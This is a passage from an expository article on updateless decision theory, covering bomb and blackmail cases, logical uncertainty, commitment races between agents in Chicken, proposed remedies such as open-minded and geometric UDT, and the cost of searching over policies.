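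Defenders can question whether the disposition and the act deserve different verdicts. Andreou suggests that an agent should evaluate actions and ways of deliberating in the same manner, either as wholes or as they unfold over time, and that the best action and the best way of deliberating will then agree. The disposition to refuse and the refusal are parts of one successful policy when judged from before the blackmailer's forecast, and both lead to ruin when judged from after the demand arrives. Schwarz reaches different verdicts because he judges the disposition at the earlier point and the act at the later one, though he can reply that the later point is when the agent has to act.

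In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez thinks that allowing for resoluteness creates a conflict between two functions of a theory of rationality, guiding action and assessing it. This fits the blackmail case, where the person deciding wants to know what will happen next, while someone assessing their conduct may want to know how well that way of deciding does in general.

### A bomb in the box

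In his critique, MacAskill gives an example in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left Left empty. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had forecast Right and so had planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

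MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box, so a real agent that sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. A commenter pointed out that in that case UDT recommends Right, because the prediction did not depend on how the agent responds to a bomb. The problem is harder if the predictor predicted how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb.

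Let V be the value in dollars that the agent places on its life.

| Response to a bomb in Left | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, costs nothing | Bomb, costs V | V × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Bomb, costs $100 | No bomb, costs nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless V is more than about $10²⁶, far more money than there is in the world. If the agent values its life at $1,000,000, as the hitchhiker does, the risk of burning to death costs it $10⁻¹⁸ on average. At that value, Right is the better policy only if the predictor is wrong more than about once in 10,000 times. A UDT agent therefore takes Left, even though it can see the bomb.

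CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of each option's payoff must choose the option with the highest payoff. UDT violates the principle here, and MacAskill considers this result worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

In his comments, Demski defends taking Left by comparing the agent to a gambler. A gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor and loses was not necessarily foolish to accept it. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it, and should judge them by how they do over that whole process. Under MacAskill's own description, an agent that would take Left would almost never see the bomb.

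The comparison leaves out a difference that matters to MacAskill's side. A gambler who has lost can no longer withdraw the stake, but the agent looking at the bomb has lost nothing yet and can still save its life for $100. The two positions are alike only if the agent's policy already determines what it will do, and the dispute is over whether the agent should let the policy do so.

The commenter who asked what the simulation saw thought one form of MacAskill's argument succeeds against UDT as a theory for people. Someone who sees the bomb may be the simulation. If they care only about what happens to themselves, they can reason that a simulation will end no matter what they choose, while a real person who takes Left will burn, so they should take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to histories of the world, and a history does not mark which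 person in it is "me".

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before opening their eyes. The first commenter agreed, but had no answer for somebody who says they made no such commitment and will now take Right. He did not think this mattered for artificial agents, since their designers don't need to make them selfish in this way.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replaces the bomb with a test of commitment that lasts thirty years. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A 99.9% accurate predictor wakes you only if it predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Let waking up be worth W to you and losing the leg be worth −L. Being someone who will cut it off is worth 0.999 × (W − L) on average, and being someone who won't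 is worth 0.001 × W. The first is better if L is less than about 99.9% of W. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy to cut off the leg after thirty years awake.

But this case differs from Parfit's hitchhiker only in the delay and in what the agent gives up. Anyone who would pay the driver $1,000 but keep the leg has to explain why paying is rational and cutting off the leg is not. They might say that they owe the driver something, or that a reputation for honesty is useful, but neither reason supports UDT. Anyone who would follow UDT in both cases has to accept that a rational person might cut off a leg when nothing further depends on it.

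### Reading UDT as a theory of commitment

One way to reduce the disagreement is to treat UDT as a theory of what to commit to, and to use CDT or EDT to judge which acts are rational. Both sides favor binding oneself in advance, but nobody can foresee every situation in which it would help. An agent might therefore make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. It would then act as UDT recommends. It could agree with MacAskill that taking Left in the bomb case is irrational, and still take Left because of its earlier commitment.

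MacAskill reaches a similar division differently, by proposing to apply CDT to everything that can be better or worse, including acts, dispositions and rules. On this view, defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He says that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", because its defenders mostly ask which procedure an agent should run. Bentham's Bulldog likewise grants that something like FDT may describe the dispositions worth having, but insists that this is a different subject from rationality.

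Treating the agent's behavior as a commitment makes it easier to understand, but a commitment doesn't produce all the behavior UDT requires. A general commitment is clearly worth making for forecasts that nobody has made yet, though it is harder to justify for a coin the agent already knows has landed the wrong way. Someone who learns that Omega's coin came up heads before making the commitment would lose $100 by including that coin. The best commitment to make today therefore leaves out some payments that UDT requires, just as the CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday makes no provision for Sunday's predictor.

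The reading also assumes that the agent can bind itself. A person can sincerely resolve to take Left and then take Right when they see the bomb. If a predictor could foresee this, the resolution would not have helped them. A program that always carries out its policy does not have this weakness, so the reading may suit artificial agents better than people. It may not matter much to their designers whether philosophers call the resulting acts rational.

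### When to stop updating

An agent that decides to stop updating keeps what it has already learned and judges its later choices by the beliefs it held when it stopped. So even if agents that update would rewrite themselves to stop doing so, that is no reason for designers to build them updateless from the beginning, with a prior that ignores what the agents or the designers already know.

Suppose the designers are 99.9% sure they live in world A rather than world B, but they build a UDT agent whose prior gives each world a probability of one half. In world A, a being asks the agent for $100. In world B, it gives $10,000 to any agent that would have paid in world A. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 by the agent's prior, but 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 by the designers' beliefs. The agent will pay no matter how much evidence it sees that it is in world A, so the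 designers will almost certainly lose $100.

The designers could avoid this by giving the agent their own beliefs as its prior. But they will keep learning after they switch it on, and in bargains of this kind the agent will keep acting on what they believed at that time. Some critics therefore want an agent to keep updating at least until it knows more than the people who built it. This objection applies only where somebody's behavior depends on how the agent would respond to observations it has not made. It is unclear how often that happens outside thought experiments.

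Waiting is also difficult, because an agent that still updates would like to fix its current beliefs as its prior on the first day, while the designers may want it to wait until the thousandth. They would have to make it unable to rewrite itself, or give it beliefs that make it wary of doing so. Until then, it could not make the commitments that UDT makes possible, and predictors who examined it would treat it as an agent that cannot make them. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 does not help the designers choose the day, because its proof works for any prior, whether the agent adopts it in complete ignorance or after years of learning.

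## Committing before knowing enough

If an agent stops updating while its beliefs are poor, it can follow the policy that is best by those beliefs and still do badly. Waiting would improve its beliefs, but rivals may commit first, and then its best response may be to give way.

### A policy is only as good as the prior

In puzzles like counterfactual mugging, the probabilities are given. A real agent has to learn which puzzle it is facing, and UDT makes that difficult. In 2024, Demski described an Omega that asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would have paid the $100. Under the prior, each payment is worth $4,950, as in a single counterfactual mugging, so a UDT agent keeps paying. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 because of a toss whose result it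 has known for nearly two years.

Some people are content with that. Demski was more worried about strange possibilities that have significant probability under a broad prior. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one half to a world run by lizards, who reward agents for behaving updatefully everywhere else. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent will refuse to pay even a one-time Omega on Earth. No-mega had the same effect, but Demski's point is that years of life on Earth would bring an updating agent's probability of being in the lizards' world close to zero, while a UDT agent would keep using one half.

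A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too, since such an agent might give up apples for life in the hope of a reward in heaven. Demski replied that evidence can change an updating agent's mind about heaven, and its designers can correct its estimates. Only the prior probability matters to a UDT agent. The commenter thought the agent just needed a reasonable prior, and that working out what is reasonable was a task for philosophy.

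### A coin made of mathematics

An agent can also be uncertain about facts that computation alone could settle, which is called logical uncertainty. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it had been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so it values a policy of paying at $4,950. If the agent then calculates that the digit is even and updates on this, it will refuse to pay.

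People who would pay after a coin toss often want to pay here too, because the two bets look the same before anyone has done the calculation. Paying here requires an agent to be updateless about computations as well as observations. But while a coin that landed heads could have landed tails, it is a contradiction for an even digit to be odd, so Omega has to work out what the agent would have done in one of two worlds when only one of them is logically possible.

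The agent also has to consider how Omega picked the digit. Paying is the better policy if the prior probability of an odd digit is above 1/101 (about 1%). Someone who had already calculated many digits could offer the bet only on even ones and collect $100 every time from an agent that still assigned odd digits a probability of one half. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, suggests that Omega could avoid suspicion by asking the agent for a random number before explaining the game and using it to choose the digit.

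No agent can ignore every computation. An agent whose prior was fixed before any arithmetic was done would be uncertain even that the first digit of pi after the decimal point is 1. It also could not compare two policies, because comparing them is itself a computation. An agent that is updateless about logic therefore has to start with some calculations already done, and somebody has to decide how many.

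Soto describes this as a trade-off. Knowing the digit could help the agent in ways it can't foresee, but acting on it would break the agent's agreement with the version of itself that would have found an odd digit. If the agent knew that the digit would be useful only on a quiz show, it could plan to use it there and ignore it when dealing with Omega. Usually, though, it doesn't know what a fact will be good for. The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because a decision based on all the facts is updateful, and others can predict and exploit it. If the decision doesn't depend on the facts, the agent is still relying on its prior to make it.

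### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In another version of Newcomb's problem, an agent does worse because it has more computing power. The philosopher Gary Drescher described the case, and Slepnev wrote about it in 2011. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it learns the forecast before it chooses. If it updates on the forecast, it takes both boxes, since the contents of box B are now fixed and known. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason that an agent which knows the forecast will take both boxes whatever the forecast is. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to run the simulation might have received $1,000,000.

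A stronger agent could get the million by adopting the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" before running the simulation. The predictor could foresee this policy just as easily. The agent would then treat the result of its own computation the way a UDT agent treats an observation.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two exact versions in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable. The agent looks first for a proof that some act earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

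| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | Searches ZFC, up to a fixed proof length | Searches Peano arithmetic without limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| **Second version** | Searches Peano arithmetic without limit | Searches ZFC, up to a fixed proof length | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent's search is finite, so the predictor can trace it to the end. The agent can prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that it does. It therefore finds a proof that one box earns $1,000,000 and no proof of anything better. In the second version, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and learn the forecast. If the forecast is one box, the agent proves that taking both earns $1,001,000. If the forecast is both, it proves that taking both earns $1,000 and finds no proof that one box earns more. It takes both either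 way, and the predictor can prove this with its stronger axioms.

A commenter on the post partly defends the agent in the second version. The agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent has some reason to doubt that the forecast will match its choice. But its search finds a proof that taking one box earns nothing and no proof that it earns a million, which is a worrying basis for a decision. Another critic thinks that the predictor in Drescher's story doesn't depend on the agent's decision at all, and that the story just stipulates an empty box.

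Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which being able to predict the other player is a handicap. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1, which it does. The agent could do better with a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees, provided the human knew about the policy and responded by writing 5. If he wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing.

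### Updating on computations only

Some people accept UDT's answer when Omega's bet depends on a coin toss but reject it when the bet depends on a digit of pi. They would have an agent remain updateless about observations but update on everything it calculates. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin toss, cooperates with its copies and takes one box against an ordinary predictor. But it gives up the $4,950 that the bet on pi was worth in advance, and it gets only $1,000 from a predictor it can simulate.

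Defenders of updating on logical facts consider the resulting losses tolerable. They doubt that bets on mathematical facts will be common, and an agent that expects one can still bind itself, for example by building a second agent to carry out the policy. In return, an agent that updates on logic never has a reason to avoid thinking. An agent that is updateless about logic has to commit itself while it still knows little about mathematics or how others reason, so its commitments may be foolish.

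Soto objects that nobody has drawn a sharp line between computation and observation, and cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no such line separates truths of logic from truths of fact. For example, an agent that multiplies two numbers itself has done a computation, but if it reads the product off a calculator, it has observed the same fact. One defender replies that the line is clear enough for an agent with a defined input channel, because whatever comes through the channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a computation. This definition is precise, but it lets the agent turn an observed fact into a computed one by redoing the multiplication itself.

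Soto also objects that even if every agent classified facts the same way, some might see an advantage in not updating on computations. An agent that thought carefully about such a rival would realize that the rival would never give way, and so would give way itself.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, called this problem the commitment race in 2019. He considered agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any threat they believe. When two of them meet, each wants to have committed first.

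The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Go straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one driver is certain to go straight, the other does best by swerving. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers a different one. A speaker on the podcast AXRP (2023) said that telling players to play an equilibrium predicts little when a game has several. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, the other does best by swerving, and the first driver gets 3.

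Suppose a driver has to decide whether to commit before finding out if the rival has. The rival is already committed to going straight with probability q, and otherwise gives way to a committed driver. If neither commits, both swerve. The driver can expect:

- Commit: 0 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 3q
- Stay uncommitted: 1 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 − q

Committing is better when 3 − 3q > 2 − q, that is, when q < 1/2. At q = 0.3, committing is worth 2.1 and staying uncommitted is worth 1.7.

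| Beliefs about the rival | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both drivers think q is 0.3 | Both commit and crash | 0, 0 |
| One thinks q is 0.3, the other 0.7 | The first commits, the second swerves | 3, 1 |
| Both think q is 0.7 | Neither commits, and both swerve | 2, 2 |

The drivers in the first row calculated correctly, and each expected a payoff of 2.1. Their shared belief that commitment is rare is false because everyone who holds it commits. In the last row, the drivers think commitment is common, so none of them commits and their belief is false too. Deciding whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken with the same payoffs, so the drivers can't escape the game by committing earlier.

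A driver could avoid the crash by looking first, but a driver known to look first and give way to anyone already committed will meet more committed rivals. Thinking hard about how a rival reasons can reveal its commitment just as watching it can. Kokotajlo therefore says that "first" and "later" in these races don't refer to clock time. The agent that commits first is the one that chooses its commitment without having learned of the other's.

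Adopting UDT is like making many commitments at once, so a UDT agent can lose a commitment race, or both agents can commit and do badly. Demski once described two UDT agents in a room as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Exact copies that receive the same input avoid this danger, because they know they will either both commit and get 0 or both refrain and get 2. Agents whose choices are only loosely related are still at risk.

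Threats have the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a computer virus. Once released, it will cost him and a stock-trading program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident of being paid, so a program with a policy of refusing is safe. But if he had committed to releasing it whatever he predicted, and the program had committed to refusing, each would lose at least $150 million.

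Even agents that want to be fair can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas for dividing gains, so they disagree about which demands are reasonable. In the number-writing game, a player who thinks 6 is their fair share and a player who insists on 5 will both get nothing, though they would have reached an agreement if either had asked for one dollar less.

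One objection is that a commitment has no effect unless the other side learns of it. In a game of Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold, so the rival gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is also a commitment to act on one's present beliefs whatever the rival does. If both drivers wear one and each thinks the other will probably swerve, both go straight and crash.

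### Would rational agents race?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. In his example, two players are dividing $10. He considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6 or nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), so a player who foresaw this response would have nothing to gain by demanding $6.

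The same method works in Chicken if we take 2 as the fair payoff. A driver who meets a committed rival goes straight with a probability slightly above 1/3, so the rival averages slightly less than 2/3 × 3 = 2. The driver's average payoff against a committed rival falls from 1 to slightly below 2/3, but the driver gains 1 for each rival the policy deters from committing, because both then swerve. The policy is therefore worthwhile if it deters more than about a quarter of the rivals who would otherwise have committed. It doesn't deter rivals who never considered how the driver would respond.

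Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle races safely, but he wasn't confident that people would build such AIs. Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in theory, having thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai thought the answer might be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or that they do some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

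In 2024, Soto and Yudkowsky argued about whether being updateless would help superintelligent AIs avoid conflict. Soto had written that it wouldn't be enough on its own, and had sometimes described updateless agents as scared to learn things. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize this description. He said an updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. He allowed one exception, in which some perverse agent accepts a loss in order to punish the updateless agent for having learned something.

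Soto agreed, and conceded that the talk of fear might have been an unfair caricature. He also accepted that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs to do as well as possible by a given prior. But the agent still uses its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. In Chicken, an updateless driver whose prior puts q at 0.3 will choose to go straight whatever it later learns about the rival. It doesn't fear the information, but if the rival has the same prior, they crash. Soto had seen no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would arrive at compatible priors or ideas of fairness.

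Soto argued that greater intelligence may not solve this problem, because some tasks get harder as the agent gets smarter. A stronger Go player can beat a human more easily, but has no easier time beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. Yudkowsky said that Soto's argument deserved a longer answer than he had time for, and in this exchange he gave no argument that different priors would converge.

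### Letting the agent revise its prior

One proposed remedy is to let an updateless agent improve its prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who writes as SMK introduced the idea in 2023 to handle possibilities an agent has never thought of, as distinct from those it is uncertain about. When the agent becomes aware of such a possibility, it works out what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under the corrected prior.

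They use a version of Chicken in which the rival moves first and can forecast the agent's response perfectly. The agent knows about rivals who swerve if they forecast that it would go straight in any case. It hasn't thought of reckless rivals, who go straight whatever they forecast. With the payoffs used here, the agent's choice is:

| Agent's response to a rival that goes straight | Payoff against a forecasting rival | Payoff against a reckless rival |
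|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 3, because the rival swerves | 0 |
| Swerve | 1, because the rival goes straight | 1 |

At first the agent plans to go straight, expecting 3. Then the rival goes straight, which the agent had thought impossible, and the agent realizes that reckless rivals exist. Let c be the prior probability it should have given to reckless rivals. Going straight is the better policy if 3 × (1 − c) > 1, or c < 2/3. If c is 0.7, the open-minded agent swerves and gets 1, while an agent that kept its original prior would crash. If c is 0.1, the open-minded agent goes straight and crashes with the reckless rival, as would a UDT agent that had started with that prior.

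A forecasting rival can exploit this. If it foresees that going straight will make the agent think of reckless rivals and then swerve, it goes straight and gets 3. Macé and his co-authors also define a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would let a rival exploit it, but that agent crashes into reckless rivals. They prove that no agent can always avoid both faults, and they prefer the exploitable one because it does what it would have wanted to do had it been fully aware from the beginning.

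Kokotajlo was not convinced that this stops the race, because agents would now compete to do things that others hadn't thought of, to change the others' priors. He compared the open-minded agent to someone who gives in to threats and takes comfort in thinking they would always have wanted to.

Open-mindedness also doesn't keep the two drivers who each put q at 0.3 from crashing. They had already considered that the rival might be committed, so learning that it is adds no new possibility. They would withdraw only if they discovered something more, such as a better principle for setting priors that put q above 1/2. If both discovered it in time, each would get 2, but if only one did, that driver would get 1 and the other 3.

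Demski's 2024 defense of open-mindedness covers mistaken probabilities too. He imagines a designer who is unsure which of two priors is right for an AI, when the AI will be able to find out. Even if the designer wanted the AI to be updateless about everything else, they would want it to update on this. Demski thinks we are in a similar position because we are still finding out which prior we endorse.

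Demski considers a rule under which the agent's prior lags behind its evidence but eventually takes in every fact. The agent would keep paying Omega for fresh coin tosses, but would at some point stop paying for the same toss. To the possible objection that any updating gives the agent's earlier self a reason to rewrite it, Demski answers that this assumes the earlier self trusts its prior. The later tiling theorems don't show that a prior deserves to be trusted, either.

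A lagging prior would help a driver who plays Chicken often. Suppose 60% of rivals are committed but the driver's prior is 30%. The driver commits and averages 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, when staying uncommitted would have averaged 1.4. Once its prior has caught up with the actual rate, the driver stops committing. This doesn't help two drivers who meet only once, because they have no earlier games to learn from.

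### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski later proposed a way to stop an agent from sacrificing one possible world entirely for the sake of another. He began with an Omega that makes the same request five times, based on one coin toss, to an agent that has $500. UDT maximizes the average of what the agent ends up with in the two worlds, so it pays five times, leaving nothing in the world where it has to pay. The economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximizes the *product* of the two sides' gains. If both worlds would get nothing without an agreement, the products are:

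| Times the agent pays | Money in the world with prizes | Money in the world without | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned this idea into a general procedure:

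1. Divide the prior into hypotheses.
2. Work out what each hypothesis would get if the agent simply updated on its evidence. This is the fallback.
3. Choose the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback.

His example is an AI whose designers think people's true values are equally likely to be about rainbows or about puppies. The AI can find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, UDT recommends finding out and acting accordingly. This is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

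The result changes if, under each hypothesis, what the AI would do in the other world counts as much as what it does in the actual one. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while finding out is still worth 95. An AI using UDT therefore makes rainbows even when it can see that people value puppies. Demski's procedure rules this out because the policy would score 0 under the puppy hypothesis, below the fallback of 90. No policy in this example improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so an AI following Demski's procedure acts on what it finds out.

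A commenter thought the correct answer was always to make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world is real. Demski agreed that this would be right if people valued rainbows and puppies in equal shares. But he was considering people who have one set of true values, don't know which it is, and would rather have those values satisfied.

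In Chicken, suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that the rival is committed and that the rival will give way, and its fallback is to stay uncommitted. The fallback pays 1 under the first hypothesis and 2 under the second. Committing pays 0 and 3, which is 1 worse under the first and 1 better under the second, so the agent stays uncommitted. Two such agents swerve and get 2 each. But the agent would also refuse to commit when the probability q that the rival is committed is only 0.05, even though committing is then worth 2.85 and staying uncommitted 1.95. This is because even a very unlikely hypothesis can rule out a policy that does worse than the fallback under it.

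The outcome depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If it treated both possibilities as a single hypothesis, it would maximize the ordinary average, commit at q = 0.3 and crash into another agent that did the same. The division also matters in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses won't pay, because it gets nothing in return in the world where it pays. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probabilities to make the division matter less, but an unlikely hypothesis could still rule out any policy that scores below its fallback.

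Demski points out another weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no acceptable policy can benefit either. The product is then zero for every acceptable policy, even one that would benefit all the other hypotheses. A broad enough set of hypotheses could contain an opposite for each of its members, and then no policy would benefit them all.

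### Delaying commitments

Another way to prevent crashes is to change how agents make commitments rather than how they reason. In one proposal, a shared system such as a blockchain or an international body records when each commitment arrives. An agent can revoke its commitment during a fixed delay, after which it becomes binding. Each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment. An agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the decision of one that committed earlier, but not the other way around.

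Suppose Alice and Bob both put q at 0.3. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob commits a second later, before seeing what she did. During the delay they discover the conflict. Bob submits the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I revoke mine", which gets him 1 if she keeps hers and 3 if she doesn't. Alice expects this and keeps hers, so she gets 3 and he gets 1, instead of 0 each. If each was equally likely to commit first, each had an expected payoff of 2 beforehand, the same as if neither had committed.

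Alice and Bob still race to be first, but coming second is no longer a disaster. The proposal also lets them use the delay to look for a better bargain. With these payoffs, they would gain nothing from a different bargain, because the total is 4 whether one driver swerves or both do.

Bob can still refuse to revoke his commitment, hoping to frighten Alice into revoking hers, especially if he wants a reputation for never backing down. The rules also work only if agents can't make binding commitments elsewhere, and an agent that expects to win races has little reason to accept them. The rules are hardest to apply to the agents that worried Kokotajlo most, which forecast each other without communicating, because those agents have no common clock and may never use a shared system.

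### Making a crash less harmful

If agents can't agree on who should give way, they may still be able to agree to reduce the damage when neither does. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer call such a change *safe* if it leaves nobody worse off however the players would have played the original game. People who let programs act for them can adopt a safe change without predicting what the programs will do.

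Suppose the owners of two driving programs install a device that turns any crash into a near miss, worth 0.5 to each owner instead of 0. They also instruct the programs to choose as they would have without the device. If both programs put q at 0.3, they both commit, and each owner gets 0.5. The device doesn't change any other outcome.

The instruction is essential. A program that took the device into account would value committing at 3 − 2.5q instead of 3 − 3q, and would commit whenever q was below 2/3 instead of 1/2. Without the device, two programs that both put q at 0.6 would stay uncommitted and get 2 each. If they took the device into account, they would value committing at 1.5 and staying uncommitted at 1.4, so both would commit and get 0.5 each.

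Each owner at q = 0.6 would therefore be tempted to let their own program take the device into account, just as Dai's two designers were tempted to add a hidden exception. The owners can rule this out if they can inspect each other's programs, as in a program equilibrium. Even then, the device doesn't determine which owner gives way. If both programs commit, the owners share a total of 1 instead of a possible 4.

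## Specifying the procedure for an artificial agent

Dai wrote UDT for artificial agents, but nobody has yet turned it into a program that works outside small puzzles. McAllister's formula for UDT 1.1, in which the agent picks the policy f with the highest total of M(f, E) × U(E), shows what a programmer would have to supply:

- a prior over the worlds the agent might be in
- a utility function, U, that rates complete histories of those worlds
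- a way to judge what would follow from each policy, which is the job of the mathematical intuition, M
- a search through the policies for the best one

Every expected utility theory needs a utility function. UDT adds only the restriction that the function can't depend on which person in a history is "me". The other three items are harder to supply for UDT than for rival theories.

### The cost of searching

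If an agent chooses between two actions at each step and receives one of two observations between steps, its policy needs an entry for each sequence of observations it could have seen. That means one entry for the first choice, before it has seen anything, two for the second, four for the third, and so on.

| Steps | Entries in a policy | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion |
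| 6 | 63 | About 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10³⁰⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion policies per second would finish the five-step problem in about two seconds and the six-step problem in almost 300 years.

An ordinary planner avoids these numbers. If the environment responds only to what the agent does, the planner can find the best action at the last step for each possible history and then work backward. Over five steps, the agent has to choose after only 341 possible histories of actions and observations. This method fails when a predictor's behavior depends on several entries in the policy at once, because the best entry for one history then depends on the entries for others.

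In the worst case, an agent has no faster way to find the best policy than trying policies one by one. Suppose an environment pays $1 to an agent with one particular policy and nothing to any other, and the agent can only try policies and see what they earn. With five steps, a million attempts would have about a 0.05% chance of finding the right policy. This limit follows from counting the policies, so it doesn't depend on any conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. It does assume that the agent can't read the environment's program, which might immediately reveal the rewarded policy.

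### Which environments can an agent learn?

In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts about adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024; the pen name of Alexander Appel) blames such environments for a decade of slow progress. Learning theorists call a set of environments learnable if a single algorithm eventually does well in every one of them. Some sets are too varied to be learnable. Suppose a learner has to predict which ten-digit binary strings have some unknown property. If every pattern is possible, seeing the answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 strings gives no information about the other 24.

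Environments that respond to whole policies are even more varied. For any algorithm, some environment rewards every policy except the one the algorithm follows, so no algorithm does well in all of them.

A defender of UDT can reply that the agent only has to do well on average by its prior. Diffractor answers that any prior that gives good results must already concentrate on a much smaller, learnable set of environments. Describing a single ten-step environment that can respond to policies in any way takes about 10³¹¹ numbers. A UDT 1.1 agent also relies on information of this kind, all of which the programmer has to put into the prior at the start. The theory doesn't explain where the programmer gets it.

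Diffractor therefore considers only environments in which each choice has a separate effect. In a *locally affine* environment, making an action more likely after one history changes the probability of a later observation by a fixed amount, no matter what the agent would do after other histories. The programmer can then list how much each entry in the policy affects each observation. The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, shortens the list again by recording only how each choice affects expected utility, as an earlier version of the agent would have estimated it.

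| What the description covers | Numbers needed for ten steps |
|---|---|
| Any response to the whole policy | About 10³¹¹ |
| Separate effects on each observation | About 4 million |
| Effects on expected utility only | About 2,000 |

The last figure still doubles with every step. Diffractor suggests grouping similar situations to slow this growth, but doesn't know a principled way to do this.

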